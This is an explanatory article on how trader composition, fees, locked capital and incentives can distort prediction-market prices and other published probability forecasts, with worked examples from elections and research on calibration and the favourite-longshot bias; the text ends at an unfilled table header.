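# Biased Demand and Incentives in Published Probability Forecasts: How They Distort the Number and How to Detect It

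## What counts as a distorted forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, from 0 to 100%. Betting exchanges, survey researchers, forecasting websites and individual experts publish these forecasts on subjects from elections to the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The numbers can be distorted if the people who bet or answer share a bias, if the audience prefers some numbers to others, or if the forecaster gains from reporting a figure that differs from what they believe. Most readers still take them as summaries of the evidence.

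President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October 2026. On the morning before the vote, the price on Polymarket, a blockchain-based betting exchange, implied a 20% chance that he would win and an 80.2% chance for the right-wing senator Flávio Bolsonaro, according to Exame's *Plataforma preditiva Polymarket dá mais de 80% de chance de Flávio ganhar* (2026). Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, showed 22.2% for Lula and 77.5% for Bolsonaro. But the pollster Datafolha had the two men level at 50% of valid votes, and Quaest had Bolsonaro ahead by 45% to 44%, within its margin of error.

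The mix of bettors could have shifted that 80.2%. Brazil's government had banned both exchanges earlier in the year, so people inside the country could reach them only through a virtual private network. If the remaining bettors sympathised with Bolsonaro, their money could have raised his price.

The audience could have mattered too. The Daily Upside's *Midterms to Subject Prediction Markets to Reputational Stress Test* lists CBS, CNBC, CNN, Fox Corp. and Dow Jones among the news companies that have partnerships with the two exchanges. A forecaster with a large audience has a reason to favor errors that the audience will forgive, as when a broadcaster overstates the chance of rain because viewers resent being caught in unexpected rain. No single person sets a market price, so this pressure would have to work through the traders.

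Someone might also distort the price for gain. A wealthy supporter, for example, might buy Bolsonaro contracts at a loss to make him look like the winner. Pedro Heitor de Araújo, a lawyer who advises Brazil's prediction-market association, conceded this in Exame's *Mercados preditivos dão quase 80% de chance a Flávio apesar de empate* (2026), but argued that other traders would bet against such a buyer until the price returned to its earlier level. All three are possible, and a reader cannot tell from the price alone whether any of them occurred.

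### Distortion, honest error and disagreement

A published probability is supposed to report the best estimate, which is the probability supported by the evidence available at the time. A distortion is a systematic gap between the two that comes from who takes part or what they gain.

A large price move is therefore not in itself a sign of distortion, because the best estimate changes with the evidence. In November 2026 the Kalshi price for OpenAI announcing a stock-market listing by June 2027 fell from over 50% to about 28% within the month. Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026) connects the fall to the shares of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had lost almost 30% from their first-day peak. If that explanation is right, traders were responding to new evidence, as they should.

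Honest error is different from distortion. Joshua Clinton, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, suggested in The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) that sophisticated traders in the Brazilian market may have over-corrected for the risk that polls understate support for right-wing candidates. If so, the price was too high, but the traders were trying to get it right and stood to lose money if they didn't.

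Sincere forecasters can also read the same evidence differently. Through the autumn of 2024, US election markets gave Donald Trump a chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did (Crane and Strumpf, 2026, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*). Critics attributed the gap to a trader base of young men who liked cryptocurrency. But the gap alone could not show that the market prices were distorted, since traders and modellers might have weighed the polls differently.

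A single outcome does not settle whether a forecast was distorted. After Lula's victory, Landymore (2026), in *"Prediction" Markets Were Comically Wrong About the Brazilian Election*, treated the miss as a failure of the markets, while The Irish Times' *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026) disagreed. Spokespeople for the exchanges correctly pointed out that events with a 20% chance happen all the time, but the same reply could excuse any miss.

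One election result is some evidence of whether a price was distorted, but not nearly enough to settle the question. Suppose that either the price was sound and Lula's chance was 20%, or the price was off and the evidence supported 50%. His victory is 2.5 times as likely in the second case. By Bayes' rule, a reader who gave the second case one chance in five before the election should now give it about 38%. If Bolsonaro had won, that figure should have fallen to about 14%. Even proof of a gap wouldn't show what caused it, because partisan bettors and Clinton's over-correcting professionals would both produce a price near 80%.

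A correct outcome doesn't prove that a forecast was sound either. Before polls closed in the November 2026 US midterms, both exchanges gave the Democrats about a 75% chance of taking the Senate, according to IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms*, and the Democrats took it. They could easily have done so if the evidence had supported 60% or 90% instead. Kalshi also reported that the favourite won 98% of the statewide and congressional races, but most such races are not close, as Clinton noted, and picking their winners takes little skill.

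Lists of misses have the opposite fault, because they include only cases where the favourite lost. The Daily Upside cites a candidate for governor of Wisconsin who was priced at 95% and lost her primary, and a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles who was priced at nearly 80% and missed the runoff. The exchanges opened more than 28,000 markets on the midterms alone, so some heavy favourites will lose even if every price is sound.

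### How the four kinds of published probability are made

A market price comes from trade in contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. In the benchmark model that Crane and Strumpf adopt, the price equals the dollar-weighted belief, which is the average of the traders' beliefs weighted by the money each trader commits. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade on that belief for an expected profit. A trader who believed that Lula's chance was 50% could buy contracts at 20 cents and expect to gain 30 cents on each, before fees. Such buying pushes the price up towards 50 cents.

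A survey median involves no trading, since a researcher simply asks a group for their probabilities and publishes the middle one. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%, and it stays at 5% if the most worried respondent goes from 60% to 99%. The median is much more sensitive to who answers. If two more people answer 30% and 40%, it rises to 20%, though none of the first five changed their answer. A respondent who knows the others are mistaken can submit only one answer and usually earns nothing for being right.

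A platform aggregate lies somewhere between these two. Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users enter probabilities without staking money, publishes a median of their current forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In the site's example, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% produce an aggregate of 60%, which falls to 50% when the user at 60% withdraws. Users earn scores that count towards leaderboards, medals and sometimes cash prizes. One such score, the Peer score, compares each user's accuracy with everyone else's on the same question.

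A well-informed dissenter on Metaculus can therefore earn points, but cannot give their own forecast more weight. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a commenter's complaint that users cannot size their bets, so someone bluffing counts as much as an expert. The complaint leaves out that this rule also stops a rich or reckless participant from having an outsized effect on the number.

Personal statements, such as a figure given in an interview or essay, are the least constrained forecasts because no procedure governs how the speaker arrives at the number. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* complains that pundits who put attention ahead of accuracy rarely answer for their claims. The complaint is fair, although Metaculus markets an alternative. The site has pages that show public figures' predictions beside its users' forecasts, which makes them easier to compare, but it doesn't pay anyone to correct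 the speaker.

Only the market price, then, has a built-in reward for correcting other people's errors, in the strict sense that a trader profits by moving the published number towards the truth. Markets differ in whether the reward is large enough and whether anyone with better information trades.

### Odds and the odds multiplier

The survey median above moved from 5% to 20%. Odds are a better unit than percentage points for comparing distortions, because a shift of 15 points is an enormous change near zero and a modest one near 50%. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. At 5% the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. At 20% they are 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The shift therefore multiplied the odds by 19/4, or 4.75.

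That factor is the odds multiplier, m, which is the published odds divided by the odds of the best estimate. Multiplying the best estimate's odds by m gives the published odds, which convert back to a probability with p = odds/(1 + odds). For example, a best estimate of 60% has odds of 1.5. If m is 4.75, the published odds are 7.125 and the published probability is about 88%.

| Best estimate | Published probability at a multiplier of 4.75 | Shift in points |
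|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 |
| 20% | 54% | 34 |
| 60% | 88% | 28 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 |

A multiplier of 1 means no distortion, and one below 1 means that the published number is too low. The measure treats an event and its opposite alike, since a distortion that multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by 4.75 divides the odds of avoiding it by 4.75. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is 4.75 times as likely when the event is coming as when it is not would also multiply a reader's odds by 4.75. A distortion of that size therefore misleads about as much as fabricated evidence of that strength.

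The multiplier is only as accurate as the best estimate used to calculate it. If the evidence before the Brazilian runoff supported a 50% chance of Bolsonaro winning, the Polymarket price had a multiplier of about 4. But he was narrowly ahead in four of the five national polls released two days before the vote, and even level polls can justify an estimate other than 50% when pollsters have missed in one direction before. With a best estimate of 60%, the multiplier falls to 2.7.

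### Calibration, the Brier score and sincerity

One outcome shows little, so useful evidence has to come from many. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happen, and likewise at other levels. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, used this test on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. They collected 6,150 markets in which users had asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The average final price was 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets ended in Yes. At those averages the odds multiplier is about 1.2, a small but real lean towards Yes. In markets about outside events, the gap between the average price and the share ending in Yes was only 0.9 points.

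The cause of the gap is less certain than the gap itself. Prices were not too high in markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as a relapse, so hope may have played a part. Chen and colleagues also consider that strangers may have known the stated goal but little about the person's habits. Either way, the reward for correcting the price did not eliminate the error.

Calibration also doesn't measure how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 50 of 100 questions end in Yes. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which questions are more likely to end in Yes. Another forecaster gives 80% to 50 of the questions, of which 40 end in Yes, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 do. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more useful.

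The Brier score reflects the difference. For one question it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Scores are averaged over questions, and lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.16. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which examines prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, splits the average score in a standard way into three terms. One raises the score for poor calibration, one lowers it for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and one measures how unpredictable the outcomes were. On Manifold, the personal markets fell short mainly in telling likely events from unlikely ones, so a statistical correction for the lean improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

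Comparing forecasters by Brier score takes as many outcomes as checking their calibration. For the 2024 national race, Crane and Strumpf report daily scores between 0.166 and 0.185 for four market-based forecasters without tight betting limits, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models. All of these scores depend on the same result, so the gap is not decisive. A constant forecast of 57% to 59% for Trump would have produced the markets' scores, and a constant 50% would have produced 0.25. Their results from state and Senate races are more informative, though races decided on the same night tend to swing in the same direction.

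The Brier score also gives a forecaster no reason to shade, that is, to report a number that differs from their own belief in order to gain something. Suppose a forecaster believes 20%. If they report 20%, they expect a score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If they report 5% to look decisive, they expect 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.1825, which is worse. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A formula that gives forecasters no reason to shade is called a proper scoring rule.

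A plausible-looking scoring rule can still reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who forecasts whether a fair die will land on six and honestly reports 17% averages 0.72 under this rule, but reporting 5% raises the average to 0.80. Metaculus instead uses a logarithmic score, which is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It also penalizes confident mistakes severely.

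A proper scoring rule makes reporting one's true probability the best strategy only if the forecaster cares solely about the expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that this guarantee fails when only the top scorer wins a prize. It can also fail when the forecaster has a book to sell or an employer to please.

### The order of checks

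Someone who suspects a published probability can save effort by taking the cheap explanations first.

1. For a market price, look for ordinary reasons why a price differs from a probability, such as fees or money that traders must lock up for years.
2. Ask whether the traders lean one way, and whether the money that sets the price leans with them.
3. Look for anyone who would pay to move the price.
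4. For a survey or a forecasting panel, compare the people who answered with the wider group they stand for.
5. Ask which numbers the audience rewards.
6. Ask what the forecaster gains from this number over a neighbouring one.
7. If nobody could score the forecast or collect on a bet, as with human extinction, work out what other evidence could stand in for outcomes.
8. Where outcomes do exist, test the track record for a consistent lean.

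A public figure's stated probability of an AI catastrophe skips the first four steps. The eighth step is still possible, but only by using that person's forecasts on other questions that have already resolved.

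## Reading a market price before suspecting the traders

Fees, the spread between buying and selling prices, and the cost of tying up money can move a market price away from the best estimate, even if no trader favours an outcome. For an unlikely event that is years away, the gap can be very large. Someone who ignores these effects may blame the traders for an error that comes from the terms of the contract.

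### What a price reveals about beliefs

Even inferring the traders' average belief from a price requires assumptions. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what can be inferred from a price when traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. In his model, each trader has a fixed budget whose size is unrelated to their belief, and no trader is big enough to move the price alone.

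Suppose a Yes contract costs P and a No contract costs 1 − P. A risk-neutral trader who thinks the chance of Yes is higher than P expects a profit on every Yes contract and spends the whole budget on them. One who thinks the chance is lower spends everything on No. If a share s of the money goes to Yes, traders buy s/P Yes contracts and (1 − s)/(1 − P) No contracts for each dollar in the market. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so these two quantities must be equal, which happens only when s = P.

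The price is therefore the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At 30 cents, 30% of traders put the chance above 30% and 70% put it below. How far above or below doesn't affect the price, because slightly optimistic traders bet everything they have, just as certain ones do. The mean belief is lowest if the optimists are all barely above 30% and everyone else is near zero, which gives 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. It is highest if the optimists are certain and everyone else is just below 30%, which gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51%. At a price of P, the mean belief lies between P² and 2P − P².

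This range is widest in percentage points at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%, and Manski concludes that prices near zero or one are much more informative. Measured in odds, though, the range is narrowest at 50 cents. At a price of 5 cents, the mean belief could be as low as 0.25%, so the odds implied by the price could be 21 times the odds implied by the mean belief. At 50 cents, the two differ by at most a factor of 3.

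The bounds can still rule out some mean beliefs. At Polymarket's price of 80.2% for Bolsonaro, they run from about 64% to 96%, so risk-neutral betting alone could not have produced that price from a mean belief of 50%. Manski notes that if richer and poorer traders hold different beliefs, the same range applies to the dollar-weighted mean belief.

The extreme cases require unusual traders, though. A price of 30 cents can reflect a mean belief of 51% only if 30% of the traders are certain that the event will happen, the rest put its probability just under 30%, and everyone is willing to bet everything on the slightest edge. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with models in which traders are risk-averse and stake more as the gap between their belief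 and the price grows.

The simplest version assumes traders have log utility, meaning that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to them however rich they are. At price P, a trader with wealth w and belief q then buys w(q − P)/(P(1 − P)) Yes contracts, where a negative number means buying No. Purchases of Yes and No must balance, so if wealth is unrelated to belief, the gaps q − P must average to zero and P must equal the mean belief.

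For example, suppose three traders have $1,000 each and put the chance at 10%, 20% and 60%. With log utility, the price is 30 cents. The optimist buys about 1,429 Yes contracts, matching the total of about 952 and 476 No contracts that the other two buy. If the optimist's belief then rises to 99%, the price rises to 43 cents. Under Manski's assumptions, the price would be 33 cents in both cases, because a third of the money is on Yes.

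Real traders may be more or less cautious than log utility assumes. Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for a risk-neutral trader and 1 for log utility, and Gjerstad cites typical estimates between 0.5 and 1.5. For coefficients in that range, he calculated prices close to the mean belief under several single-peaked distributions of beliefs. When beliefs are symmetric around their mean, a coefficient between 0.5 and 1 puts the price between the mean belief and 50%, and a coefficient above 1 puts it further from 50% than the mean belief is. Mildly risk-averse traders can therefore overprice unlikely events even if their beliefs are right on average.

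Wolfers and Zitzewitz estimated that when beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean belief. The gap between them grew when the spread was doubled, and it was largest near 0 and 100%. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush traded at 55 cents, and about 62% of poll respondents thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several belief distributions and degrees of risk aversion that fitted both figures, and the implied mean belief stayed close to 55%. This was a favourable test because the gap is smallest near 50%, and they had to assume that the public's beliefs resembled the traders'.

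The replies are convincing for prices between about 20 and 80 cents, where a reader can usually take the price as the traders' mean belief. They are less convincing at 2 cents, where a one-point gap could mean that the price is double the mean belief. Neither reply shows that the mean belief is correct.

### Fees and spreads

A market usually has two prices at once. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces Kalshi's screen for a contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the inflation figure came out, traders could buy Yes at 32 cents or No at 72 cents. Buying No at that price amounts to selling Yes at 28 cents, so the spread was 4 cents. Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade, although the midpoint was 30%. A single purchase of Yes at 32 cents would have raised the displayed probability by four points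 with no change in the evidence.

Fees widen the range of probability estimates at which traders have no reason to trade. At the time, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an existing offer a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract. That brought the cost of Yes to about 33.5 cents and No to about 73.4 cents. A trader who put the chance between 26.6% and 33.5% could not expect to profit by accepting either offer. They could post a better offer and wait, but other traders might ignore it or accept it only after bad news had made it a losing trade.

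Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, added fees to a log-utility market in which the price would otherwise equal the true probability. Traders whose beliefs are close to the price, and therefore most accurate, drop out. The effect on the price is small for most contracts. With a flat fee of one cent, prices of the least likely outcomes fell to about 15% below the true probability in relative terms, compared with about 3% under Kalshi's formula. Fees of this kind lower longshot prices, so they don't explain an overpriced longshot. But Whelan also describes a fee on winnings that raises longshot prices above the true probability, so the exchange's formula is worth checking.

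Fees have a much larger effect on returns than on prices. Under Kalshi's formula, the buyer of a 5-cent Yes contract paid a fee of about a third of a cent, or almost 7% of the stake. The buyer of the matching No contract at 95 cents would have paid the same fee, about 0.35% of the stake. Longshot buyers can therefore lose money after fees even if the price is exactly right.

The smallest price step matters for very unlikely events. In the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi contracts traded in whole cents from 1 to 99. If the best estimate of an event's probability was 0.1%, even the lowest possible price implied odds about 10 times as high as that estimate did.

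### Money locked up for years

Suppose a contract settles in three years, the true chance of the event is 2%, and the exchange pays no interest. Someone who buys No must put up the full price, 1 − P, and leave it there until settlement. They have a 98% chance of receiving $1, which is worth 98 cents on average. If the same money could safely earn 4% a year elsewhere, it would grow by a factor of 1.04³, or about 1.125.

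Buying No is the better investment only if 0.98 is more than 1.125 × (1 − P), which means that No costs less than 87.1 cents and Yes trades above 12.9 cents. Even if every trader knew that the true chance was 2%, they would have no reason to correct a price of 12 cents.

If the true chance of Yes is q, the yearly return elsewhere is r and the contract settles in T years, buying No has a higher expected return than investing elsewhere only when the Yes price is above 1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T. This threshold rises quickly as T increases.

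| Time to settlement | Yes price above which buying No pays, if the true chance is 2% | Odds multiplier at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 5.8% | 3.0 |
| 2 years | 9.4% | 5.1 |
| 3 years | 12.9% | 7.2 |
| 5 years | 19.5% | 11.8 |
| 10 years | 33.8% | 25 |

Selling early does not necessarily help. If a trader buys No at 87.1 cents and sells after one year, and other traders make the same calculation, the contract is then worth 90.6 cents, a 4% gain, which only matches the outside investment. Selling early does better only if the Yes price falls faster than the threshold.

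The threshold is only an upper limit, however, and the price can be lower. A trader who knows that the true chance is 2% would buy Yes only below about 1.8 cents, so they would not trade between 1.8 and 12.9 cents. The price can stay at 12 cents only if someone else is willing to pay that much for Yes, perhaps because they overestimate the chance, enjoy the gamble or favour the outcome.

The price can also drift upwards without such people. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, builds on a 2012 model by Antweiler in which the cheaper side of a contract attracts traders more easily. At a price of about 20 cents, a two-cent error offers a return of 11.1% to someone buying Yes but only 2.5% to someone buying No. If both have to beat the same outside investment, people who think the price is too low are more likely to trade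 than people who think it is too high.

If the exchange pays no interest, Maresca's extended version of the model predicts a price of about 11.5% for a contract that settles in two years on an event with a true chance of 5%. That is an odds multiplier of about 2.5. His own simulation produced a far smaller effect.

He set up 400 simulated markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. Half of the markets settled in four days and half in two years, and half of each group paid interest on the traders' positions. The true chance was either 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws, enough to estimate it fairly precisely. Without interest, the longer wait raised the average error of the final price by only 0.72 percentage points, from about 2.0 to 2.8. When he used the midpoint between the buying and selling prices instead of the last trade, the increase was 0.40 points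 and no longer statistically significant.

Paying interest removed about 83% of the 0.72-point effect, but it affected participation much more. The simulated traders put 75% of their wealth into the short markets, compared with 17% into the two-year markets without interest and 62% with it.

Maresca suggests that earlier work may have overstated the problem. His simulation is weak evidence for that, because all of its traders had good information and none had a reason to favor longshots. A real market may include people who will hold an unlikely contract at 12 cents, but the simulated traders had no one like that to bet against. Maresca also dropped traders with low risk tolerance after pilot runs because they rarely took part.

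The two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now pay interest on open positions. As of February 2026, Kalshi, which began in October 2024, paid 3.25%, and Polymarket, which began in September 2025, paid 4%. If the three-year contract above earned 3.25%, the yearly cost of holding it would fall to about 0.75%, and buying No would be worthwhile once Yes traded above roughly 4 cents.

Interest only partly solves the problem. The exchanges calculate it on a position's current market value, so if someone buys $500 of contracts and their price halves, they earn interest on only $250. Traders may also compare the contract with shares instead of savings accounts. If shares return 10% a year, as Maresca assumes, the three-year threshold without interest would be 26 cents, though shares carry their own risk. No interest rate helps if the winners could never collect, as with a contract on human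 extinction.

### Evidence for the favourite-longshot bias

If locked capital affects prices, unlikely events should be overpriced and likely ones underpriced, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias, and the errors should be larger further from settlement. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, used more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction exchange. They found the bias in distant events, while prices close to settlement were reasonably well calibrated. According to Maresca, the bias at prices of 20 and 80 cents was between 4.7 and 10.9 percentage points in markets with more than 100 days left.

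A 4% return elsewhere seems too small to explain those errors alone. Traders who could otherwise earn 4% on the capital they lock up would leave a 20-cent contract overpriced by only about 3 points a year before settlement. Either Intrade's traders wanted a much higher return or something else contributed. Maresca suggests that distant markets may look mispriced because traders know less about them. But knowing less should only make prices less extreme, and 20-cent contracts should still win about 20% of the time.

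The Kalshi data show that the bias can also appear when almost no time is left. Bürgi and colleagues collected prices from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025, daily from ten days before a contract closed until its last trade. Their sample has 46,282 Yes contracts from 12,403 events, all with at least $1,000 of trading. Their larger figure of over 300,000 contracts counts repeated prices and both sides of each trade.

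People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, including fees, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The errors in probability are much smaller than these losses suggest. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is overpriced by only 2 percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of their stake on average. The line Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all Yes prices implies that a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time, so the price overstates the odds of winning by a factor of about 1.5.

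Locked capital cannot explain this result, because ten days without interest at 4% a year costs about 0.1%. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. Traders who accepted existing offers lost 31% on average, while those who posted offers and waited lost 10%. The bias was weaker in the 2025 data than in 2024, so a correction based on the whole period may already be too strong.

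Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 588 million trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. For each purchase in a market that had settled, they calculated the return, before fees, from holding the contract to the end. The return they found on purchases below 10 cents depends on how they grouped the contracts. Polymarket lists related questions under one event, so "Presidential Election Winner 2024" contained a separate contract for each candidate.

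| How they averaged purchases below 10 cents | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Each event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |
| Each dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |

Longshots did worse in the events that dominate the first average, those with many contracts, and in the events that dominate the third, those that attracted the most longshot money. A reader who wants to correct one price has to decide which average best represents it. A downward correction makes more sense for a minor candidate in a crowded field than for a longshot in an event with a single contract.

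The errors in probability were again small. With all dollars pooled, the average longshot cost 1.17 cents and won about 0.94% of the time, so its price overstated the odds by a factor of roughly 1.2. When each contract counted equally, longshots won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. Their average return was still negative because errors on the cheapest contracts produce the largest percentage losses.

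The bias also varies by subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshots were overpriced in politics and cryptocurrency markets, whether they weighted each contract or each dollar equally, but not in sports. In technology markets, longshots lost 21% when weighted by contract and 19% when weighted by dollar, though the dollar-weighted estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

One of their comparisons is also evidence against locked capital as the main cause. In some events where only one outcome can win, Polymarket lets a seller use the same dollar as collateral against all the outcomes, which reduces the cash needed to bet against a longshot. Longshot losses were no smaller in these events, at 7.8% by contract compared with 5.9% elsewhere. But the two groups contain different events, so the comparison can't show how sharing collateral would affect a given contract.

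*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, is more directly useful for a rough correction. It covers 188,509 settled Polymarket markets and reports a recalibration slope of 1.112, with a stronger bias at longer horizons. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. The correction is to raise the odds implied by the price to the power of 1.112, which turns odds of 1 to 19 (5%) into about 1 to 26 (3.7%). This assumes that prices have no general lean towards Yes or No.

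### Adjusting a long-dated, low-probability price

Suppose a contract settles in three years, with buyers offering 11 cents for Yes and sellers asking 13.

1. Start from the midpoint, here 12%. Kalshi's headline figure is the last trade, while Polymarket uses the midpoint. If the spread is wide, carry both ends through the calculation. If the price is at the exchange's minimum, read it as "this or less".
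2. Look up the interest that the exchange pays on that contract, and subtract it from what the money could safely earn elsewhere. The difference is the yearly holding cost, c. It is 4% if the exchange pays nothing and the outside return is 4%, and about 0.75% if the exchange pays 3.25%.
3. Work out which beliefs would give a trader no reason to act. The lower end is 1 − (1 − P)(1 + c)^T, or zero if that is negative, and the upper end is P(1 + c)^T. Without interest, the range for the 12-cent contract is about 1% to 13.5%. With interest at 3.25% it is about 10% to 12.3%.
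4. If the range is narrow, correct for the favourite-longshot bias, preferably with an estimate from the same exchange, subject and time to settlement. The Polymarket slope turns 12% into about 10%. If the range is wide, leave this step out, because a slope estimated partly from distant contracts may already include some of the effect of locked capital.
5. If the range is wide, treat the price as little more than a ceiling. A contract on the same event with an earlier deadline, or a forecasting site where users stake no money, may help to narrow it.
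6. Compare the result with a best estimate from other evidence. If that estimate is 3%, the 12-cent price has an odds multiplier of about 4.4. Without interest, the holding cost alone could have left that gap uncorrected. With interest at 3.25% it could not, and one-sided traders become a more plausible explanation.

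## Checking whether one-sided traders have moved a price

If fees and locked-up money cannot explain a price, the next possibility is that its traders lean one way. Traders' leanings affect the price only if they change how the traders bet. Critics of prediction markets often infer a lean from who the traders are, but people don't have to bet on the outcome they want. For example, a supporter of Kamala Harris who expected Donald Trump to win in 2024 could make money by buying Trump contracts.

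### The selection-gap model

Crane and Strumpf start from the dollar-weighted belief. If trader i gives the event a probability qᵢ and has a weight λᵢ that reflects the money they commit, the price is

P = Σλᵢqᵢ / Σλᵢ

Subtracting the best estimate from both sides shows that the error in the price is the average of the traders' errors, weighted by money. Errors in opposite directions cancel. Age, sex and politics are not in the formula, so they matter only if they are correlated with beliefs among people who commit money.

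A distortion caused by who takes part therefore needs two ingredients. One is the selection gap, Δ, which is how far the traders differ from the wider group on some trait when each trader counts according to their money. The other is the dependence of beliefs on that trait, ρ. In the election version of the model, each trader imagines that the electorate is closer to their own politics than it really is, and ρ is the fraction of the distance by which they misplace it. To a first approximation,

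P − best estimate = k × ρ × Δ

where k converts a misjudgement of the electorate into a change in the chance of winning.

The distortion is zero if either ρ or Δ is zero. A market of only Republicans can price an election correctly if they judge the race without regard to their politics. A market of people who all overrate their own side can also be right if the money is split between the sides in the same proportion as the voters. Otherwise, these traders push the price towards the party that has more of the money behind it, which may not be the party that critics have in mind.

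Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some event. Enthusiasts believe the chance is 35%, and everyone else believes it is 20%. Enthusiasts are rare in the public but supply 80% of the money in the market. The price is then 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 20% = 32%, an odds multiplier of about 1.9. If the enthusiasts had also believed 20%, the price would have been 20% however much money they brought.

Ten times as many traders in the same proportions would leave the price at 32%, because a larger crowd reduces only random error. If individual beliefs scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 equally weighted traders typically differs from 32% by 2 points, and the average of 10,000 by 0.2 points. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* cites the 2020 US presidential election as a case where prices showed clear signs of bias despite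 a deep pool of traders.

Money from neutral traders, who don't share the enthusiasm, moves the price back toward the best estimate. If they add three times as much money as the market already holds, the enthusiasts' share falls from 80% to 20% and the price falls to 23%. To bring the price within one point of the best estimate, the market would need $14 from neutral traders for every $1 from enthusiasts.

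Neutral traders have less incentive to correct a price as it gets closer to the true probability. At a price of 32 cents, a No contract costs 68 cents and is worth 80 cents on average, a return of nearly 18%. At 23 cents, the return is less than 4%. If the contract settles in a year and pays no interest, and traders can earn 4% elsewhere, they stop buying No contracts when the price falls to about 23 cents, even if they have unlimited funds.

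These figures also depend on people betting in proportion to how much they disagree with the price. If traders were instead risk-neutral, as in Manski's model, and bet all their money however slightly they disagreed with it, the price would start at 35% and the extra neutral money would bring it all the way down to 20%.

### What Kalshi's traders did in 2024

Crane and Strumpf tested the model on anonymised records of Kalshi's election markets from 4 October 2024, when Kalshi first listed them, to election day on 5 November. The traders were unrepresentative. About 86% were men, who supplied 97% of the money traded, and just over half of all traders were under 30.

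Men voted for Trump by 55% to 43%, so critics could reasonably expect a tilt towards him. But the heaviest traders lived mostly in Democratic cities, which suggests the opposite. The average American lived in a zip code that voted 49.3% Republican. The average Kalshi trader, weighted by trading volume, lived in one that voted 27.7% Republican, a selection gap of almost 22 points towards Harris.

A gap that large could have seriously distorted the price. Suppose each trader had misjudged the national vote by only a tenth of the difference between their own area and the country. On average they would have put Trump's share about 2 points too low. If the uncertainty about his share had a standard deviation of 4 points, they would have given him about a 29% chance in an even race. Kalshi's price for Trump averaged about 57% in the last month, close to his odds on other exchanges, so ρ was probably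 very small among the traders who set the price.

To measure the dependence directly, Crane and Strumpf had to infer each trader's politics from their zip code. They counted a trader living where the vote went 80–20 to Trump as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They then compared how Republicans and Democrats, counted this way, had divided their money. The "partisan gap" in the table is the share of their money that Republicans put on Republican outcomes minus the share that Democrats did, in percentage points.

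| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of volume | Money on Trump in the main contracts | Partisan gap, all election markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
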